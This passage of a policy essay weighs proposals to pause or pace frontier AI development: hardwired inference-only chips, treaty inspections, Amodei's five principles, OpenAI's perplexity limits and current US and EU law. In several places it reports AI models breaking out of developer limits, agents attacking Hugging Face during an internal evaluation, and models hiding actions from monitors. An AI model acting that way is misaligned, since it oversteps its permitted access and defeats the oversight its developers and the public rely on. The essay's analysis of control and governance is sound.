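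History also gives Barnett less support than he claims. One of his examples is Germany, where a three-month moratorium on some nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 became a permanent phase-out. But the German parliament had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, and it voted again in 2011, so the moratorium did not become permanent merely because nobody ended it. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds that people have delayed or given up a wide variety of technologies, including some that had seemed inevitable. This suggests that long restraint is sometimes possible without a world government, though none of those technologies promised as much profit as AI.

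Barnett also complained in 2023 that the arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract and had little to do with the behaviour of real systems. The incidents of 2026 have weakened this point because real models broke out of the limits their developers had set, though this doesn't show that extinction is likely.

The harm from a permanent pause depends on whether we count future generations or only people now alive. On Bostrom's assumptions, it would leave people now alive with 40 years of life instead of 1,400, which is almost as bad for them as extinction. If only they count, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points but had a 5% chance of never ending would have no net benefit. If future generations count, a permanent pause is much less bad than extinction, because people would still be born and could later change their minds. In either case, requiring a vote to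 renew the pause reduces the risk that it becomes permanent.

### Carlsmith's case for building brakes

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, disclosed his employer at the start of his March 2026 essay and said he spoke only for himself. He supports what he calls capability restraint, the ability to steer or slow AI development when safety requires it. He wants governments and companies to build it now, even if they do not use it immediately.

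Carlsmith is most optimistic about national regulation. A company would have to explain in detail why its next step is safe, and a neutral third party would have to agree before the company could proceed. He thinks these explanations should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power stations and commercial aircraft. He also sees value in a leading company using its lead to work on safety, although this can't gain more time than the length of the lead.

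Carlsmith prefers restrictions that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to satisfy them, over a single pause meant to solve the problem permanently. Alignment research would continue throughout, and AI systems would do much of it because human researchers are too few and too slow. He rejects the idea that people worried about safety should abandon this research and campaign only for a ban.

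Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by several years. He puts the break-even point somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point of risk reduction a year and thinks this is "quite easy" to achieve, at least for the first few years. That is plausible if the initial risk is around 20%, as the worked example shows, but it is an intuition, and he has no measurements of how fast research reduces the risk.

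He also criticises people who would pause even for a risk of 1% or less, or who demand something close to formal proof before development resumes. Waiting also has risks, so a good rule has to compare them with the risks of going ahead. This criticism applies to the exit conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, which don't account for what happens during the wait.

Carlsmith's greatest fear is that restraint would concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft, but no neutral body has that role between rival countries. Those countries might merge their AI projects, or one of them might use military superiority to impose restraint on the others. In either case, whoever ended up in control could abuse that power. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments,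 and that a badly designed pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

Strict rules would limit the products of his employer, Anthropic, but they might hurt less careful competitors more. His proposals go well beyond what any AI company has to do today, and he is more open to stopping than Amodei is. He states the numbers his argument depends on, so a reader can check most of it without trusting him.

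### How the objections change with length

Some objections apply to a pause of any length, even a few months. Developers in other countries may carry on, and companies will look for gaps in the definition of a covered model. An exemption for national security, which Bostrom mentions, could push work from civilian companies into secret military projects. Campaigning for a pause can also divide the public, whether or not the pause ever happens.

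Some costs of a delay grow with its length, but at different rates. Forgone benefits rise roughly in proportion, so a two-year delay forgoes about twice as much as a one-year delay. In the example above, the overhang grows 7.5-fold every year, so it is a minor problem after six months and a severe one after five years. The background risk of war or pandemics also accumulates. Enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper, and the measures needed to keep it working give governments more power. Belrose's objection also gets stronger with time, because researchers have less left to learn from the existing models.

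A short pause has different weaknesses. It ends before the work is done, and inspections take about as much effort to set up for six months as for three years. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to support another one when they need it.

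## Could a pause of several years be enforced?

The United States and China could probably enforce a pause of several years if both wanted one, because training a frontier model still takes more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months. Enforcement would get harder every year, mainly because better methods would let a secret project train such a model with fewer chips. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers might catch up in about six months to a little over a year.

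### What changes between a few weeks and ten years

A company can keep a promise to stop for a few weeks because it values its reputation and loses little business in that time. But every extra week gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Over several years, new companies would appear that had never promised to pause, and a ten-year pause would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

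*The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Smuggling and ordinary trade could spread chips so widely that nobody could rule out a large untracked stock. Advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across many small sites, would make such a stock more useful. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would make restrictions unenforceable, so governments might find out only after the limit had been passed. Companies are also racing to automate AI research, which could lead directly to dangerous models and leave governments unable to restrict the research.

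A pause can become harder to enforce over time, even while every country complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Both would declare their chips, admit inspectors and train models only in audited data centers. But total computing power would keep growing during the pause, so a country that began to cheat in the fifth year could advance faster than one that began in the first. The agreement therefore has to leave each side enough time to notice cheating and respond.

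### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on how to keep training chips from accumulating. They proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would make inference-only chips, which run finished models, instead of chips that can train frontier models.

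During inference, data passes through the model in one direction and the weights stay the same. Training also requires chips to work backwards through the network to calculate how to change each weight, and inference-only chips restrict the operations this requires. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that even a large number of these chips would not be practical for training a new frontier model. Manufacturers could also configure the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards.

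The most restrictive design builds a single model into the chip. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the chip uses about 200 watts and generates roughly 17,000 word fragments a second for each user, though the speed is the company's own figure. At 8 billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips. The chip accepts adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, but if no adapter could correct a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner would have to replace the chip.

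More flexible inference chips are easier to misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years. Some chips now sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be adapted for training without much effort. Designers would have to deliberately make future chips bad at training, and well-funded developers would work hard to get around the restrictions.

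The plan depends on few companies being able to make advanced chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by Holliday, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician William Fithian, who all co-wrote the paper. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

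That control may weaken during a ten-year pause. American export restrictions have encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and Huawei began mass production of a new AI chip in March 2026. AI Central's *Unforeseen Consequences* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic suppliers will provide 86% of China's AI chips by 2030. Fithian points out that China still needs foreign components and can build only the second-best type of lithography machine. Even so, a plan that relied on denying China chips would be less effective in the second half of the pause, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories.

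### What would happen to existing chips?

Governments would have to register the training chips already in use and check that nobody was training new frontier models on them. Owners would phase out these chips as production of inference-only chips increased. This might not take long, because heavily used AI chips last only one to three years, according to Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*. But a cheater could keep chips in storage to reduce wear.

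Fithian expects most chips to be easy to find because they leave a trail of invoices and tax records. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and another of the paper's authors, estimated that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of chips. This estimate is optimistic because a government that wanted to hide chips could also hide the records.

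Inspectors also have ways to detect training on chips that their owners say are used for inference. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect this kind of training even when it is hidden among inference work. An operator could make detection less reliable by varying the amount of real work in each step.

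Even a 99.9% success rate might not be enough for ten years. If there were 20 million training chips in the world, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Training a model with ten times as much effective computing power in the same time would take about a million chips using today's methods, or 50 times the hidden stock. If methods became three times as efficient each year, as in the overhang example, the hidden chips would be enough after

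ln 50 / ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years.

| Speed of research on training methods | Until 20,000 chips could match Astra | Until they could train a model with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| Half speed | 2.9 years | 7.1 years |
| Quarter speed | 5.9 years | 14 years |

Finding 90% of the hidden chips would gain only about two more years if research continued at full speed. Slowing the research matters more, and in this example a ten-year pause fails unless research slows to well below half speed. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept the general point, since they make the length of the pause depend on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

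### What would continue during the pause?

Krueger says the plan would not severely damage the US economy. Companies could continue to sell existing models, and their customers could find new uses for them. In Mint, his co-authors add that chips built for a single model would become more attractive because new models would not make them obsolete so quickly. They also acknowledge that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

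This makes a collapse in AI services unlikely, but investors could still lose a lot of money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft committed more than $650 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026, according to AI Central, and some of that spending makes sense only if the companies can train better models.

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how companies can use more computing power for inference, either to improve a model's performance for customers or as part of training inside the laboratory. Inference-only chips would make the use in training much harder but would not affect the use for customers. A company could still give a model longer to work on each problem, or run thousands of copies together, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

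Which models are approved therefore matters as much as how the chips are designed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly argues that if developers have already trained a dangerous system, governments need to control inference and gain little from restricting training. Approved models might also help researchers find more efficient training methods, which would shorten the times in the table.

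Safety researchers have a different problem, because some of their experiments require training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most technical and political effort into checking that computers only run permitted models. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. The October paper proposes scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training chips for declared projects that others could inspect. These would help, as long as staff could not use them to develop the next frontier model.

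Stopping production of training chips would make a pause harder to reverse than a promise alone would. A new president could withdraw from an agreement quickly but would then have to wait for factories to produce the chips again. That delay would be a drawback if researchers solved the safety problem early.

### A treaty with thresholds and inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an international agreement in 2025 that relies much more on inspection. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could continue safely, rather than for a ten-year term.

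The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Owners of clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move them to monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about

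10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or four years, to reach the ban. An undeclared cluster just below the limit would therefore be of little use to a cheat with today's methods.

Inspectors would monitor chip factories, count chips and check what their owners used them for. If one country suspected another of a violation, it could ask for a special inspection. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, force against the facility. The threat of force might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war.

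The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. This addresses the weakness in the worked example. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, explains that this might be feasible because progress in methods still depends on rare and expensive skills, so there are relatively few people to watch. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centers, and officials would have to monitor scientists' work for years. A hardwired pause interferes less with research but leaves the weakness in the worked example unaddressed.

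Critics doubt that any treaty could hold. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers, and argues that American military protection did more than the treaty to prevent their spread. The treaty's record is better than this suggests, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. But an AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers, whereas a single secret project to build superintelligence might be enough to cause a disaster.

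### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026 wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools for automated AI development. One of their main worries was that AI systems with the wrong aims might take over much of the work of building their successors.

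The letter calls for building the tools to slow AI development, not for an immediate stop. If no one can verify a slowdown, a company or country that joins one has to trust its rivals. People who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to build these tools, which also makes the letter easier for a company's employees to sign. But governments could spend years developing the tools without ever agreeing to use them. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, possibly in recognition of the political climate.

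Researchers have proposed some of the tools needed to enforce a pause. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company record what it uses every chip for and publish the totals. In their example, pacing reduces the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, while 51% is used to serve customers. They admit that their basic method is too easy to cheat but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, even under pressure. That would be accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, but the audits might miss a small project during a complete stop.

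A complete stop could be simpler to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving models, including those used only inside a company. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference. More selective methods would come later because they take more work to set up.

### Would China continue without the United States?

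ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following closely lets them train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already tested, so if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would too. For example, if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from.

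Restrictions on computing power would also set the leader back less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If effective computing power grows 7.5 times a year, a developer that gave up half its chips would fall back only about four months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without losing its lead.

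This is a good argument for slowing down, but not for a long unilateral stop. If Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, they would catch up with American developers six or seven months into a pause, or a little over a year if they gained nothing from American work. A shortage of chips might delay them further, but probably not for ten years. Holliday told Nautilus that an American pause might encourage China to consider one, but the October paper studies only a pause that both countries want. Krueger says the plan works without trusting China because inspectors could verify it, but China would still have to take part.

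China also has reason to be suspicious. A pause proposed by the leading country could keep China permanently in second place, and many of the companies the plan relies on are in countries allied with the United States. An agreement that let China catch up to the existing frontier might be fairer, but American politicians would find it harder to accept.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit training. Axios reported that after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it simply an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. Nautilus, in its later interview, still described both governments as refusing to slow AI through regulation. So far the dialogue is evidence that rivals can discuss the danger, but not that they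 will accept limits.

### A rival's own view of the danger

The rivalry objection assumes that China would want to win the race, but whether it does depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think the race is. Suppose a government values winning at 1, a joint pause at 0 and a disaster at −10. If cheating leads to disaster with probability *p* and otherwise to victory, its expected value is

(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*.

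This is positive only if *p* is below about 9%. A government that thought the risk was 20% would keep to the pause even if nobody could catch it cheating, but one that thought the risk was 2% would cheat unless inspections and penalties deterred it.

Even a frightened government might race if it expected its rival to race anyway, because stopping alone would not remove the danger. Each side needs evidence that the other has stopped. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows how fragile a pause can be without agreed inspections. Verification is central to Fithian's plan, in which each country's willingness to pause would depend on its ability to confirm that the other was pausing.

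Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also argue that the two countries are in a repeated game, in which the gains from cheating today may be smaller than the losses after the agreement breaks down. This argument works for ordinary violations but less well if a secret project could produce superintelligence, because the cheater might then be too powerful for anyone to punish.

Holliday thinks that political will may be the hardest part of the plan but that attacks on critical infrastructure could change it rapidly. Putting inference-only chips in place would take much longer, which supports Carlsmith's case for preparing early to enforce a pause.

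## Can permanent rules do the work of a pause?

Permanent rules can achieve much of what a pause would if officials can block a dangerous model before its developer trains or uses it, and if the developer has to wait for them to finish checking. None of the AI laws that the EU, California and New York have passed meets both conditions. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed most of the missing powers for the United States. People who want to start with a pause doubt that an agency could learn to use such powers in time.

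### The case for standing rules, and the case for pausing first

Unlike a pause, which stops every model above its threshold, a regulator can stop one dangerous model and let the rest continue. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, starting in March 2019. Airlines could still fly other aircraft, so the agency could take its time. An AI agency could similarly hold back a model that hides its actions from monitors while leaving safer ones on the market.

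Standing rules also continue to apply to new models after a pause would have ended. If companies have to report incidents, an agency can turn each new kind of failure into a test for later models. *Radical Optionality* urges governments to start building the capacity for this now.

But the FAA had approved the 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and it grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. Learning from accidents works only if the accidents are small enough to recover from.

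Rules can also be weaker than they look. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore have force only if the center had the staff and tools to evaluate every frontier model on time.

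The AI Futures Project wants a pause before permanent rules. Lifland writes that the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He supports several of Amodei's permanent rules, so he and Amodei disagree mainly about what should happen before an agency can apply them.

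The case for pausing first depends partly on how soon dangerous models arrive. Even a law as quick as California's SB 53 takes about a year, and a new agency would also have to hire and train its staff. But most kinds of pause would also need an act of Congress, and a Congress that cannot agree on mandatory tests is unlikely to agree on a complete stop. Fist and Khan take a middle position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, arguing that the government should prepare now for a possible slowdown of automated AI research, using measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be overblown.

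### Amodei's reasons and his five principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked.

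In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The first reason is much stronger against a long American pause than against a short one or one that China joins. The second is an argument against any delay, including the slowdown he wants. His case therefore depends mostly on his belief that careful companies can make the risk very small, which is hard to test before the most capable systems exist.

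His legislative outline has five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

**Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Covering internal use is an important addition, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But companies would still be assessing their own models and safeguards.

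Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test models for biological and cybersecurity dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined procedure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already called for mandatory tests in June. Under Anthropic's framework from that month, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies so that developers could not choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Lifland expects disputes over the power to block because nobody can yet measure these risks well, but he supports it and prefers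 it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

Every frontier company would have to admit **embedded evaluators**, who could check what it does during training as well as test the finished model. Anthropic already works with some, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows them in at least some form.

Amodei's model is bank supervision, which shows that access is not enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as at similar banks, but they had not made the bank fix the problems in time. Embedded evaluators would need to report to someone who could order a company to stop.

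A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

**Safety standards tied to capability.** An agency would set capability thresholds, and the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety and security. For that company, the rule would work like a pause that ends once safety and security have improved enough. Amodei proposes no figures. Officials would also have to apply the rule to training runs before anyone knew exactly what the model could do. To handle this, they could require tests at intervals during training.

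Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a safety measure matches a model's abilities. But a cap also slows harmless research, and it becomes less effective as companies learn to do more with the same computing power. While safety tests are still poor, a cap is probably the more reliable rule, and an agency could relax it as the tests improved.

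### How much does a waiting period slow progress?

Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. It would produce about 3.0 models a year. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would lengthen each cycle to 195 days and reduce output to 1.9 models a year. A 14-day wait, as in Anthropic's own trial, would make each cycle 134 days and reduce output to 2.7 models a year.

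These figures assume that work on the next model stops completely during the wait. But the staff could still prepare data, write code and run experiments with older models. If this work goes at a share *s* of its normal speed during a wait of *w* days, a cycle lasts

120 + *w*(1 − *s*) days.

| Speed of work during the wait | Models a year with a 75-day wait | Models a year with a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
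| None | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Half speed | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 80% of normal speed | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Full speed | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the company works at 80% of its normal speed during a 75-day wait, the wait slows it by about as much as stopping all work for 14 days. A wait has the most effect when the new model is much better at research than the old one, because the old one is then a poor substitute. That is also when a rapid chain of self-improvement would be most worrying. But producing fewer models does not always slow progress, because a company could use the extra time to collect more chips and make the next model a bigger step.

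Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

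A speed limit of this length therefore gains months, while Lifland thinks safety requires years. The wait may be more valuable for what researchers learn during it. As Mynavi News explains, it gives people time to examine a new model before that model helps shape its successors. They might then find a hidden flaw before it affects the next model.

Models can still do safety research during the wait. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Safety research is difficult to separate from capabilities research because, as Nora Belrose argued in 2023, some work serves both purposes. Embedded evaluators could inspect disputed projects, but the law would need to specify who makes the final decision.

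### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, agrees with some of Amodei's proposals but doesn't share the optimism behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will go well if everyone does their job. He calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, meaning that competent work and moderate caution are enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But they might not work on a system far beyond human understanding, and Amodei offers little evidence that they would. The incidents of 2026 give both men some support. Better-run tests would have prevented several of the incidents, but even well-funded companies made the mistakes.

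Mowshowitz also criticises what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", Anthropic's attempt to make good safety practices an advantage in hiring and sales so that rivals copy them. Amodei acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them justifies speeding up the field. Since Amodei admits that the strategy works to some extent from behind, Anthropic could promote safety from second place. This is a fair objection, though Anthropic would find it harder to get its rivals' attention from there.

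Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that applicants may praise a practice only to fit in, which would mislead the other companies. This is a minor problem because the effect is usually good.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Amodei's best example is the model Mythos, which he says Anthropic held back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. One such sacrifice is evidence of good intentions, but a legislator can't assume that a listed company will always make the same choice.

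The two agree that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with regulations. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. He also agrees that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

### OpenAI's "evolving limits"

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. They call for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each capability threshold, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards.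 At the first threshold, they would also have to show that people could still monitor what their models were doing.

They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* word fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*].

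A model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If it gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better.

Perplexity takes little computation and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, but it has serious faults as a basis for limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The result depends on the text in the test and on how each model divides words into fragments. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Two models with the same perplexity can also pose very different dangers, for example if a company has trained one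 of them to break into computers.

Pachocki proposed on 22 November that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thought AI might help make fundamental advances in training as early as 2027. The conditional stop makes his plan stricter in principle than it sounds. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify which milestone would end the stop, how to measure it or who would verify it.

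Altman and Brockman leave similar gaps. They write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they give governments no specific role and don't say what would happen to a company that crossed a limit. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The main difference is that Amodei would enforce the limits by law. OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies, and without enforcement its proposal has the same collective action problem as the 2023 letter.

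### What the law already requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei notes that both states already require developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

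| Law | Main duties | Strongest official response |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Order a model off the EU market, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
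| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

None of these laws gives officials explicit power to halt a training run. The European Commission comes closest because it can restrict the sale of a model or order its recall. That power gives companies a reason not to train models they could not sell in Europe, but a developer could still train such a model and use it internally to build the next one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban.

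California's penalties alone are too small to deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The law relies more on publicity and whistleblowers, whom it protects from retaliation. The safety frameworks that companies publish under it may still be useful to a future agency, which could start from what companies say they already do.

### The White House Accord and the federal draft

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't change state law. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomed it but argued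 that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal discussion draft from June, would create legal duties. It combines transparency rules with audits by licensed private organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Its thresholds for the largest companies are the same as California's, at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, though some smaller developers would also count as frontier developers. Unlike California's law, the draft would have outside auditors judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate.

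Those auditors would accept a developer's safety measures if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass if its expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. An explicit comparison is useful, but the companies that receive many of the benefits are also likely to supply most of the estimates. The draft also defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a duty that began only with deployment would not cover a company's own use of its model.

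The draft would also "federalize" state laws on the development of AI models, which would put the California and New York laws at risk. States could lose their power over frontier developers in return for national audits. In June, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state laws if the federal rules were at least as strict. Diario TI reports that by November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

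Mowshowitz would let Congress override state frontier rules only on the specific points that a federal law already covers, though he sees more room for national rules on deepfakes, content labels and child safety. A federal minimum is safer while nobody knows which rules work, because California or New York could respond to a new danger before Congress did. The drawback is that companies may have to follow several sets of rules, which is manageable for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue but harder for a start-up.

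### Would strict rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using safety rules to keep out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying in August that an agency testing models before release would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He expected such an agency to slow American companies "horribly" and let China win.

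Sacks's most specific evidence is a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. Sacks argues in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* that a start-up adjusting an openly available model above that threshold might have to comply with the full set of rules. OhmyNews also finds the timing of Amodei's essay suspicious, because it appeared just after Google released a strong competitor to Claude.

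Sacks is right that the threshold matters. If an H100 chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs

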